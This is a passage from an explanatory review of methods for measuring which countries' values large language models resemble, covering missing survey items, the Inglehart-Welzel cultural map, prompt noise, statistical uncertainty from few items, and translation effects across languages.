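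The likely direction of the error depends on the subject. Wightman and colleagues found that on questions about gay men and lesbians, recent models either gave no answer or supported equal rights. If Egyptians are mostly conservative on sexual morality, leaving out these questions makes such models look closer to Egyptian opinion than they are. The direction is harder to guess for the questions missing in China, because nobody knows how Chinese respondents would have described the fairness of their elections to an interviewer, or how candid they would have been.

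The size of the error depends on how many other questions there are. Six of the 37 questions missing in Egypt concern homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex or unmarried couples. Suppose a model's similarity to Egypt would be 0.30 on those six and 0.80 on the rest, while its similarity to another country is 0.80 throughout:

| Questions in the full set | Gap without the six | Gap with the six |
|---|---|---|
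| 259 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.083 |

The six questions barely affect the average across the long questionnaire. In a selection of 36 questions, the size of one test set drawn from wave 7, they create a gap almost as large as the one Wightman and colleagues found between Sweden and Bulgaria. They would affect a score for sexual morality alone the most, because Egypt's survey included few other questions on the subject, such as those on abortion and divorce.

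Researchers can put a limit on the possible damage by assuming the most extreme values for the missing items. DeepSeek-R1's similarity to Egypt was 0.786 on the 144 World Values Survey items mentioned earlier, and its similarity to the United States was 0.897. Suppose it also scored 0.786 on the 222 core questions that Egypt has. Even a perfect match on the other 37 would raise its score only to

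(222 × 0.786 + 37 × 1) ÷ 259 = 0.82.

Missing questions alone are therefore unlikely to explain why Egypt ranks so far below the United States. Chile was 0.002 behind the United States, so a few omitted questions in either country could determine which ranks higher.

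## How far a few questions can speak for a whole culture

Researchers who report that a model resembles Swedes, or that it holds Western values, usually reason like this:

1. On a certain set of items, the model's answers match Swedes' answers.
2. Those items represent opinion in Sweden as a whole.
3. Therefore, the model resembles Swedes in its opinions as a whole.

Missing, rewritten and unanswered items can undermine the first premise. The second can fail even if every measurement is correct. The conclusion follows only if the items represent the model's opinions as well as Swedes' opinions. Researchers can use the rest of a Swedish survey to check whether the items represent Swedes' opinions, but to check whether they represent the model's, they have to ask it many more questions.

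### The ten questions behind the cultural map

The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map is a well-known attempt to sum up countries with a few questions. It is a chart on which each country is a point. Ronald Inglehart, the founder of the World Values Survey, and the political scientist Christian Welzel based it on ten of the survey's questions. Eight of them ask:

- how happy the respondent is
- whether most people can be trusted
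- whether greater respect for authority would be good
- whether the respondent has signed a petition
- how important God is in the respondent's life
- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether abortion is justifiable
- how proud the respondent is of their nationality

In the other two, people choose the most important goals for their country and the most important qualities for children to learn at home.

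The map has two axes. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, participation and quality of life. The other runs from traditional values, which stress religion, authority and family, to secular-rational ones.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used the map to compare OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories. The 2024 journal version covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The researchers first rebuilt the map from 393,536 people's answers to the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They put all ten questions on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of answers that capture most of the differences between people. The two largest sums, PC1 and PC2, became the axes after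 a rescaling:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular)

They then told each model to answer as an average human being, used the same weights to convert its ten answers into a point, and measured the straight-line distance from that point to each country's. For every model except GPT-3, they repeated this with ten wordings of the instruction and averaged the results.

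All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland but 4.10 from Jordan. Five countries, including Egypt and Qatar, could not appear on the map because their data had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions.

Asking GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country reduced its average distance from that country's answers from 2.42 to 1.57. For Finland, though, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default answers were close to Finland's even though it could not accurately imitate Finns.

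Newer models portray countries better on these questions. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to give a percentage for each answer option on the ten questions. Naming the country cut the models' average distance from 40 countries by 61% to 71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the older study. Some of the improvement may come from asking for percentages instead of single answers. Four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

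### What the ten questions say about other opinions

The second premise is well supported for people. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two axes account for about 71% of the variation between societies, and countries' positions in successive waves correlate above 0.9. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that independent studies have found similar dimensions. Someone who knows a country's position on the map can therefore make reasonable guesses about many of its other values.

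The axes describe individuals less well, accounting for only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions in Tao and colleagues' data. The 71% figure probably also overstates how well the map would predict opinions on unrelated subjects, because Inglehart and Welzel chose questions that capture the main differences between countries.

Daryani and colleagues ran a small test of whether other questions would give the same picture. They found seven countries whose values had moved in one direction on the map and then turned back, and checked them against two other indices that Welzel had designed to measure the same dimensions. Six still turned back to some degree, but Vietnam moved in an almost straight line, so its apparent reversal may have come from the choice of questions.

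None of this shows that a model's answers fit together as a country's do. Countries where God matters less to people also tend to be more accepting of abortion and divorce. A model could give secular answers about God because its developers trained it not to claim a faith, and those answers would be a poor guide to its answers on divorce. The two OpenAI models that leaned liberal overall but conservative on religion show that models can combine opinions in unusual ways.

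Reducing ten answers to two numbers can also hide differences between a model's answers and a country's. Suppose an axis gave equal weight to two questions. A country is one standard deviation above the world average on both, while a model is 2.5 above on the first and 0.5 below on the second. Both average 1, so they have the same position on the axis, although the model is 1.5 standard deviations away from the country on each question.

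The country a model most resembles can change with the questionnaire. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models the 24 questions that Geert Hofstede's method uses to score countries on six dimensions, such as individualism. They compared the models with China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. When the prompt named no country, five models were closest to the United States, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. GPT-4 matched every country fairly well except the United States.

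On the cultural map, GPT-4 was closest to New Zealand, Australia and Iceland, and the models in general were furthest from African-Islamic countries, the group that includes Iran. Anyone who had seen only one of the two studies would have wrongly predicted the other's results. The questions may not explain the whole difference, because the studies used different prompts and settings, and Hofstede's manual advises against comparing new scores with the published national ones.

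Hofstede's scores also depend heavily on single questions. The score for power distance, which concerns how people regard authority, is

35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + a constant,

where m07 is the average answer to question 7, and so on. If the average answer to question 7 changes by half a step on its five-step scale, the score moves by 17.5 points. GPT-5's average difference from the United States was only 14.5 points per dimension. Luther and Brown found that one or two questions produced most of the differences on each dimension, so a match on all six may depend on about a dozen questions or fewer.

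Results can change with the topic even when the questions are meant to measure the same values. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 short scenarios, spread evenly over seven themes, to measure the cultural map's two dimensions. In each scenario, a model chooses between two reasonable courses of action. Across 20 models, 75.6% of choices were secular or self-expressive in scenarios about the family, compared with 54.9% in those about science. The share was also higher when models judged someone else's behaviour (79.7%) than when they acted for a user (57.3%).

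The order of the models was more stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both dimensions, although some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. A stable order helps a researcher tell which of two models is more secular, but is less useful for finding the nearest country, because that depends on a model's actual position, which shifted with both theme and role. Didenko and colleagues have not given the scenarios to people, so nobody can yet say which countries the models would resemble on them.

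Wightman and colleagues used two question sets, one broad and one limited to abstract values. They point out that people with the same abstract values can hold opposite opinions on practical matters, and they regard neither set as the more correct measure. A researcher who wants to generalise has to say whether the resemblance is in abstract values or across a broader range of questions.

### How precisely the map can place a model

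Even on the ten questions, a model's answers may vary too much to give it a definite place. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure with 12 models and the 88 countries that had complete data on all ten questions. Three of the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other nine were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Four of these came from the Chinese Qwen and Yi families, and one, AceGPT-7B, was built for Arabic speakers. All the questions were in English.

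Nguyen and Ahmad used 30 versions of the instruction that came before each question, combining ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", with three tones. The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative one demanded a direct answer. They also repeated one version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance.

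From these results, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 versions. The "signal", σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question. For Phi3-Mini on homosexuality, these are 1.40, 1.51 and 2.16, so the ratio is (1.40 + 1.51) ÷ 2.16 = 1.35. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

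Refusals left 117 usable pairs of a model and a question out of 120. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of them, or 42%, and above 2 for 14. The median was 0.87, and the worst was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
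| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Larger models were not always steadier, since GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4o mini. The questions on abortion and national goals were the noisiest, and those on children's qualities and respect for authority the least noisy.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. The larger shift is about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same study, and Nguyen and Ahmad say it is comparable to distances between countries. On average, the friendly and combative tones both moved models towards the self-expressive and secular ends of the axes. Averaging over many descriptions of the respondent, as Tao and colleagues did, therefore can't remove the effect of tone if every description uses the same tone.

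Two models could not be placed on the map. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions, and AceGPT-7B refused to answer the one on national pride. With so few questions, one refusal is enough to keep a model off the map. Nguyen and Ahmad expect such refusals to become more common, because safety training tends to make models avoid the contested subjects on which countries differ most.

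Rewording a single question also changed the results. The researchers first asked about "the role of God" to get around refusals by AceGPT-7B, and this was the noisiest of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to the survey's own wording, the median fell to 0.95.

The Western lean found by Tao and colleagues reappeared in a looser form. All ten models placed on the map, including the three Qwen models, were in its self-expressive half. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), close to the earlier study's (3.35, 0.50). But that half also contains countries such as Uruguay, so being in it is weaker evidence of a Western lean than being closest to an English-speaking or Protestant European country. The models were also far apart, with horizontal positions from 0.88 to 6.05. The direction of the lean seems fairly reliable for these models, but their exact positions, and therefore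 their nearest countries, often aren't.

### Why the ratio says little about countries

Nguyen and Ahmad's "cultural signal" is the spread between models, not between countries. Dividing a model's noise by this spread therefore shows whether its answer stands out from those of the other 11 models, but not whether the answer is precise enough to identify a country. Suppose a model's noise on a question is 0.6, the spread between models is 0.5 and the spread between countries is 2.0. The published ratio would be 1.2, which counts as a failure, but dividing by the spread between countries would give 0.3.

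If all models gave nearly the same Western answer, the spread between them would be close to zero, and even a tiny amount of noise would produce a huge ratio. The models would then fail the test because their answers were so similar. Adding one model whose answers were very different would increase the spread and lower every other model's ratio.

A model can also pass the test even when its answer doesn't identify a country. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a ratio of 0.93 on the importance of God, just under the limit, and its answers to that question had a standard deviation of 1.78 across the 30 instructions. In the World Values Survey results mentioned earlier, the average answer was 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China. One answer from Claude might help to show whether it is closer to Americans or to Chinese people, but it could hardly show whether it is closer to Americans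 or to Slovaks.

The count of 49 failures also depends on Nguyen and Ahmad's choice to add the two kinds of noise together, which they describe as a cautious upper bound. Independent sources of noise partly cancel out, so the usual method is to add their squares and take the square root. With that method, the ratio for Phi3-Mini on homosexuality is √(1.40² + 1.51²) ÷ 2.16 = 0.95 instead of 1.35, and the pair passes. The ratio also describes a single answer to a single prompt, and an average over many prompts varies less.

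Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 before drawing conclusions about culture. For a typical model in their study, that would remove four of the ten questions. Different models would lose different questions, so their results would no longer be comparable. The map's formula also needs all ten answers. It would be simpler to keep all ten questions and show how far each model's position moves when the tone and wording change. A second ratio, with the spread between countries in the denominator, would show which questions can support a claim about countries.

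### Predicting the other dimensions from a few

Khan and colleagues tested the second premise more directly by asking whether countries that are alike on some of Hofstede's six dimensions are also alike on all six. They ran the test on the published results for people in 65 countries and again on models' answers.

For the models, the researchers randomly divided the 65 countries into five groups of 13 and assigned each group to a different model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B or Mistral Large). Each model answered the 24 questions as someone from each of its countries would. The researchers then used k-means clustering to group countries with similar scores on all six dimensions, producing one reference grouping for people and another for models. They repeated the clustering with every possible set of one to five dimensions and compared the results with the reference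 groupings.

Their measure was the adjusted Rand index. It takes every pair of countries and checks whether two groupings agree that the pair belongs together or apart. It then corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

index = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two groupings agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 60%, the index is (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.5. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

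The index was close to chance for both people and models when only a few dimensions were selected, and it rose above 0.8 when most were. Selecting indulgence, which concerns how freely people enjoy themselves, brought the groupings of people closer to the reference, while selecting masculinity moved them further from it. For models, uncertainty avoidance improved the match most and long-term orientation reduced it most.

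The poor result for small selections is strong evidence against generalising from one or two of Hofstede's dimensions. The evidence is stronger because every selection was also part of the reference, which favoured a good match. A set of five dimensions includes all but one of the full six, so a high index is expected there and doesn't show that the five predict the sixth. A stricter test would group countries on three dimensions and compare the result with a grouping on the other three.

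The experiment is weaker evidence about the models' own opinions, because the researchers used country prompting, which tests how models portray countries. Each model also covered only 13 of the 65 countries, so two countries might end up in different groups because different models answered for them. Having each model answer for all 65 would be more informative.

Khan and colleagues' result is compatible with the evidence for the cultural map. Researchers divide values into dimensions because the dimensions vary partly independently, so we should not expect one of Hofstede's six to represent the others. Inglehart and Welzel chose ten questions to cover two broad dimensions, which is a better basis for a summary than a single dimension. That coverage does not establish how well the summary applies to subjects outside those two dimensions.

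### How much depends on the luck of the items

If another survey team had asked different questions on the same subjects, the model's scores would have been slightly different. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to estimate this uncertainty by treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger collection.

For a comparison of two countries, the quantity to examine is the model's lead towards one of them on each item. Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison for two models that answer the same questions, and it works for two countries in the same way. Some items are hard to match for any country, and these lower both scores together. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared variation. If each country's similarities have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the two correlate at 0.7, the standard deviation of the lead is

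√(0.20² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.155.

If the standard deviation is 0.15, the standard error of the average lead is 0.15 ÷ √n for n independent items. That is 0.047 for 10 items and 0.008 for 353, the number of World Values Survey items in GlobalOpinionQA.

A 95% confidence interval normally extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it would be about ±0.09 with 10 items and ±0.016 with 353. For a sample as small as 10, ±0.09 is too narrow, and the standard correction widens it to about ±0.11. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the ordinary formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. With 10 items, a lead of 0.09, the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria in the European Social Survey study, could be due to chance.

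The figure for 353 items is too optimistic if many of them come in batteries. A model that matches Swedes on trust in the courts will often match them on trust in the police too, so the second item adds less information than a question on a new subject. The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which Didenko and colleagues describe, corrects for this:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (b − 1),

where b is the number of items in a battery and ρ is the correlation between them. For batteries of 8 with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 7 = 3.1. The standard error grows by the square root of this, from 0.008 to 0.014. The 353 items are then worth only about 353 ÷ 3.1 = 114 independent ones. The correction can be just as large in practice. In one reading test where several questions shared each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

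This table gives the smallest number of items for which a lead would exceed the ordinary 95% margin, assuming the same standard deviation and the same batteries:

| Lead | Independent items | Items in batteries of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 108 |
| 0.02 | 217 | 670 |
| 0.002 | about 21,600 | about 67,000 |

On 144 items, DeepSeek-R1's similarity to the United States was 0.002 higher than its similarity to Chile and 0.111 higher than its similarity to Egypt. If its leads varied to the same degree, the margin of error would be about 0.025 if the items were independent and 0.043 if they came in batteries. The lead over Egypt would then be far too large to be due to chance, but no existing survey has enough questions to establish the lead over Chile.

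Asking a model the same question many times doesn't make up for having few questions. Didenko and colleagues asked most of their models each question 30 times, which produced about 6,750 answers per model. The answers to each question were almost always the same, so together they gave little more information than about 225 independent answers. Treating all 6,750 as independent would have made the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

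### Resampling whole batteries

Real batteries differ in length and correlation, so a single formula fits them only roughly. A researcher can instead estimate the uncertainty by resampling:

1. Sort the items into batteries, and count any item that stands alone as a battery of one.
2. Draw batteries at random until there are as many as in the original survey. The same battery may come up more than once, and others may not come up at all.
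3. Calculate the model's lead on the items drawn.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the leads gives the range of uncertainty.

Drawing whole batteries matters because drawing single items would treat ten questions about trust as ten independent pieces of evidence. With more than two countries, the researcher can also count how often each one comes out nearest and report, for example, that Sweden was nearest in 60% of the resamples, which is more informative than just naming Sweden.

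Suppose a survey has three batteries of questions, all the same length, and a model's answers resemble country A's more than country B's by 0.10 on trust, −0.04 on the family and 0.03 on government. A's average lead is 0.03. Drawing three batteries with replacement gives 27 equally likely results. If trust comes up twice and government once, A's lead is 0.077. If the family comes up twice and government once, it is −0.017, so B is nearer. B is nearer in 4 of the 27 draws, or 15%, so A's lead is far from certain.

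Three batteries are too few for a reliable estimate, though. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 groups for related statistical methods. If all 353 World Values Survey items came in batteries of 8, there would be only about 44 batteries.

Resampling also cannot correct for topics the survey never covered, because every draw comes from the existing questions. If a survey has no questions about guns, no resample will include any. The standard error has the same limitation. It describes how much the result might change with more questions of the same kind, but survey designers choose their subjects deliberately, not at random from everything people have opinions about.

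Suppose a survey covers 60% of the subjects that a researcher considers part of a culture, and the model's lead towards A on those subjects is 0.05, with a margin of only ±0.01. If its lead on the other 40% is L, the overall lead is

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × L.

This is negative whenever L is below −0.075, and the model is then closer to B overall. The narrow margin of ±0.01 gives no information about L. To estimate L, researchers would need answers from both countries and the model on the subjects the survey left out.

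## Translation of the questions

Even when a survey covers the right subjects, it can produce a misleading score if the model and the people answered different questions, which is hard to avoid when questions are translated. The World Values Survey's organisers write a master questionnaire in English, and national teams translate it. The English version includes the statement "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer." The Vietnamese version refers to a mother who spends too much time working, according to a native speaker who checked it for Kazemi and colleagues. People who see no harm in mothers having jobs could still agree with the Vietnamese version. A researcher who gives a model the English statement and compares its response with Vietnamese people's answers is therefore comparing answers to two different questions.

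### Three effects that are easy to confuse

When a model's answers in another language match the speakers' answers poorly, there are three possible causes:

- A language effect: the model answers the same question differently in another language, perhaps because it learned that language from different writers or from much less text.
- A translation effect: the researcher's translation asks something other than the English does, so the model answers another question.
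- A questionnaire effect: interviewers in the country used wording that differs from the English, so the people answered another question.

Only the language effect is a property of the model. The questionnaire effect is easy to overlook because it arises even when a researcher works entirely in English. Suppose 80% of Vietnamese people agreed with the official statement, but only 60% would have agreed with the English one. A model that correctly estimates 60% for the English statement then seems to be wrong by 20 points. Another model that overestimates how traditional Vietnam is could answer 80% and get a perfect score.

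### A design that separates them

A researcher can separate these effects by putting three versions of each item to the same model: the English original, the official questionnaire, and a machine translation made from the English without reference to the official version. Here are some invented results for one statement:

| Version | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Model, English original | 40% |
| Model, machine translation | 45% |
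| Model, official questionnaire | 65% |
| People, official questionnaire | 70% |

The machine translation should change the language of the English question but keep its meaning, so the 5-point difference between the two versions measures the effect of language plus any translation mistakes. The machine translation and the official questionnaire are in the same language, so the 20-point difference between them comes from wording. A researcher who used only English would place the model 30 points away from the public, although it is only 5 points away on the official questionnaire, which is the version the public answered.

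A second translation program would help rule out translation mistakes. If the model gives nearly the same answer to both machine translations, a mistake in one of them probably didn't cause the 5-point difference. Rewording the English also helps. If an English paraphrase with the same meaning changes the model's answers by 15 points, a 20-point difference between two Vietnamese versions is not unusual.

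This design shows how the wording changes a model's answers, but the wording may affect people differently. To find out, a survey organisation could randomly assign bilingual people to one version or the other. Comparing people who were interviewed in different languages would not be enough, since they may also differ in region, education or ethnicity.

### GlobalOpinionQA in Russian, Chinese and Turkish

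Durmus and colleagues used two of the three versions, the English and a machine translation. Human translations did not exist for all their questions, so they had the Anthropic model they were testing translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and then answer its own translations. They thought a language might carry traces of the people who write in it, so a question in Russian might draw out opinions closer to those of Russians.

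Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of the Russian, Chinese or Turkish public. In Russian, its answers remained closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians.

The researchers checked the translations in two ways. They scored the model on a standard translation test with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how much wording a translation shares with a human one. They also had native speakers, who were authors of the paper, rate 100 of the translated questions from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent):

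| | Russian | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU score | 36.8 | 33.7 | 31.7 |
| Average rating | 4.84 | 4.88 | 4.62 |

These ratings are good evidence that the translations were readable and mostly accurate, but weak evidence that the model answered the same questions as the survey's respondents. The raters judged translations of the English text, while people in Russia and Turkey had answered the survey organisations' own Russian and Turkish versions. A perfect translation of the English statement about working mothers would get a 5 and still differ from what interviewers read out in Vietnam.

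A few translations can also be bad even when the average rating is high. Ninety translations rated 5, one rated 3 and nine rated 1 would average 4.62. There is no evidence that the Chinese ratings were distributed this way, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

In one of the paper's examples, the English question asks whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests, or whether the government should be able to prevent this. When the prompt named Turkey, the model chose prevention, as 57% of Turkish respondents had done. When it answered in Turkish with no country named, it chose free speech and called it a basic human right. But the Turkish version is worded so that the government "can" prevent such statements, while the free-speech option keeps "should be able to". A reader could therefore take the free-speech option as a principle and the other as a description of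 the government's powers. The change in the model's answer may be partly due to this translation error, which would barely lower a rating of overall translation quality.

### Official questionnaires in 21 languages

Kazemi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model the official questionnaires. They used 94 World Values Survey questions and the answers of 29,590 people across 21 country-language pairs, such as Kenya and Swahili. They required at least 175 respondents per language and favoured languages spoken mainly in one country. They told the model to answer as a citizen of the country, using the survey's scale, and averaged its answers over three runs.

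Native speakers compared each official version with the English and noted the differences. In Hausa, a question about crime used a word for terrorism. The Swahili version used *imani* for religion, which does not fully have that meaning, and some of the Shona wording was unfamiliar. The Chinese version omitted the words "long-term care" from the statement that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Otherwise, the Chinese questionnaire differed from the English mainly in the questions it left out.

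The researchers eventually left Mandarin out of the results, along with the questions that other countries' surveys lacked. But they kept the questions with odd wording, because those were the questions people had answered. Keeping them makes sense for measuring how accurately a model predicts each country's answers, since the model and the people see the same text, but it is less suitable for comparing countries. If the Vietnamese statement about mothers is easier to agree with than the German one, Vietnam will look more traditional than it is, however well the model predicts both.

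The main result is that error rates were higher in languages with less text. The researchers counted an answer as an error if it differed from the real average by at least 50% of that average. They compared each language's error rate with the logarithm of its share of the world's websites, which ran from 49.7% for English to 0.0001% for Hausa and Shona. The share of websites accounted for 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's error rates (a correlation of about −0.66) and 72% of the variance in GPT-4 Turbo's (about −0.85). The languages with the least text had more than five times the error rate of those with the most.

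Both models are old, and the gap between the two groups of languages was already about 10 percentage points smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-4 Turbo. The error rule is also flawed because its result depends on which way a scale runs. If the real average is 4 out of 10 and the model's answer is 6, the difference is 50% of 4 and counts as an error. With the scale reversed, the same answers become 7 and 5, and the difference is only 29% of 7.

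The survey's ethics questions use a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). A model's answer that is one point off counts as an error in a country with an average of 2, but in a country with an average of 6 it must be three points off. The same miss is therefore more likely to count as an error in conservative countries, where averages are lower. GPT-4o's extra errors in languages with little text were concentrated in three subjects, including ethics.

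It is also unclear whether the language itself caused the errors, because each language was paired with its own country and the researchers did not ask the same questions in English. They acknowledge that a country's wealth, or its cultural similarity to rich countries, could explain the pattern. Swahili and Hindi stood out from the other languages with little text, and the researchers suggest that this is because English is widespread in Kenya and India. If they are right, the model learned about Kenyans partly from English text, and the amount of text about a country matters as well as the amount in its language. Published survey results in the training data could also produce such gaps. Asking about each country in English would show how much of the error disappears when only the language changes.

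### Official wording against machine translation

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came closest to the full design. They used the Political Compass, an online test of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. They gave five models the English version, the official Spanish and French versions, and new Spanish and French translations made with the translation program DeepL. Each model answered every version four times. The DeepL Spanish differed from the official Spanish in 55 of the 62 statements.

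The Political Compass is not a population survey. It comes with no answers from a representative sample of any country, so the experiment cannot measure a questionnaire effect or show whom a model resembles. It does show how much a model's answers depend on who translated the questions. The following averages, in points on the Political Compass, come from the paper's results for both axes and both languages:

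| Change of version | All five models | Without GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English to machine translation | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| English to official translation | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| Machine to official translation | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Changing the language shifted the models' positions about three times as far as changing the translation did. Some of the 0.4-point difference between the two translations is due to chance, because the models' positions varied from run to run.

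Levy Yeyati and colleagues calculated 30 differences between languages, one for each model, axis and pair of languages. They resampled the items to see which differences were robust, meaning that they did not depend on a few statements. Thirteen were robust with the official translations, and 12 of these stayed robust and kept their direction with DeepL's machine translations. The other one, which was no longer robust, was for Mistral Large, whose economic position was further left in Spanish than in English by 1.72 points with the official wording and 1.19 with DeepL's. Four of the 30 differences changed sign with the machine translations, but all four were smaller than 0.5 points with the official ones. Six differences were robust only with the machine translations, so a researcher using DeepL would have reported a somewhat different list of findings.

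The paper also reports correlations of 0.94 or more between the differences found with the two sets of translations. These are weaker evidence than they look because they depend heavily on GPT-3.5, whose position shifted far more than the other models' did. Its economic position in French was 4.8 points to the right of its position in English. Without GPT-3.5, only four models remain, and the correlations on the economic axis fall to about 0.79 for Spanish against English and 0.85 for French against English.

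Before looking at any answers, the researchers also checked the official Spanish version for changes in meaning and flagged ten statements. These made up 16% of the test and accounted for only slightly more than their share of the total movement between English and Spanish, at 17% on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis. Leaving them out did not change the direction of any robust difference.

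One weakness is that the official and machine translations were both compared with the same English answers. If the English wording pushed a model's answers to the left, both comparisons would show the same false shift to the right. The researchers' paraphrases help address this because they reworded the English as well. DeepL translated each version into German and back, which changed the wording of 53 English statements. Eleven of the 13 robust differences also remained after this rewording.

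However, the English paraphrase alone moved four of the five models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis, as far as many changes of language did. This probably explains why GPT-3.5's shift of 2.1 points to the right in Spanish disappeared. With the paraphrases, four models were robustly further left in Spanish than in English on this axis, compared with one under the official wording.

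All five models were on the economic left in every language, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language were on the libertarian side. The order of the models was much less stable. On each axis, switching from English to either Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models. Some of these pairs were almost tied, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which were 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English.

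Other researchers have found smaller differences between languages. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Weeber and colleagues put 239 statements from voting advice websites to six models in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences. The size of a language effect therefore seems to depend on the questionnaire as well as the model.

### English and Arabic items

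*Calibrated to Whom?* separates the language of the items from the language of the rest of the prompt. The paper tests JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV outputs a probability for each answer option instead of text. It answered the 24 items of Hofstede's questionnaire in English and in the official Arabic translation, both slightly reworded as questions. The prompts described 12 Saudi profiles, defined by age and gender, and 12 matching American profiles.

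The paper measures how far JEV's answers move towards Hofstede's published Saudi scores when the respondent changes from American to Saudi. In English, the answers moved 87% of the distance between the two countries' published scores, and in Arabic they moved 62%. *Calibrated to Whom?* repeats the test with eight ways of formatting the request. The answers moved in the published direction every time, and always less far in Arabic than in English. The published scores are only a rough guide to how far the answers should move.

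To find the cause of the drop, the researchers mixed the languages:

| | English items | Arabic items |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent described in English | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Respondent described in Arabic | 97.2% | 70.2% |

These figures are higher because they come from a different prompt format. Arabic items lowered the result by about 29 points on average, while an Arabic description lowered it by about 4, a drop that could be due to chance.

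Much of the drop comes from a few items. In English, the imagined Saudis agreed more strongly than the Americans that nobody should have two bosses and that employees should never break an organisation's rules. The gaps were 0.30 and 0.54 of a step on the five-step scale. In Arabic they were 0.00 and 0.06. Each of these items has a weight of 25 in Hofstede's formulas, so the changes remove 25 × 0.30 = 7.5 points from the gap in power distance and 25 × 0.48 = 12 points from the gap in uncertainty avoidance. The published gaps on these dimensions are 55 and 34 points, and the overall distance between the two countries is 94.3. The two items therefore account for

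(7.5 × 55 + 12 × 34) ÷ 94.3² = 0.09,

or 9 of the 25 points by which Arabic fell short of English.

Two of the 24 items explain over a third of the difference, so their wording is a plausible cause. But TypeSafe trained JEV mainly on English, so the model may instead process these statements less accurately in Arabic. The paper cannot separate these explanations because it uses only one Arabic translation. A second, independent translation of the two statements would be an easy test.

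### Whether a language brings a model closer to its speakers

JEV also answered with no respondent described. On a scale from its American answers (0) to its Saudi answers (1), these answers scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. Using Arabic did not bring them closer to the Saudi answers, which agrees with Durmus and colleagues' findings for Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The exception was one of the eight formats, in which the Arabic prompt asked which answer an undescribed respondent would choose and JEV's answers fell about halfway between those for the two countries.

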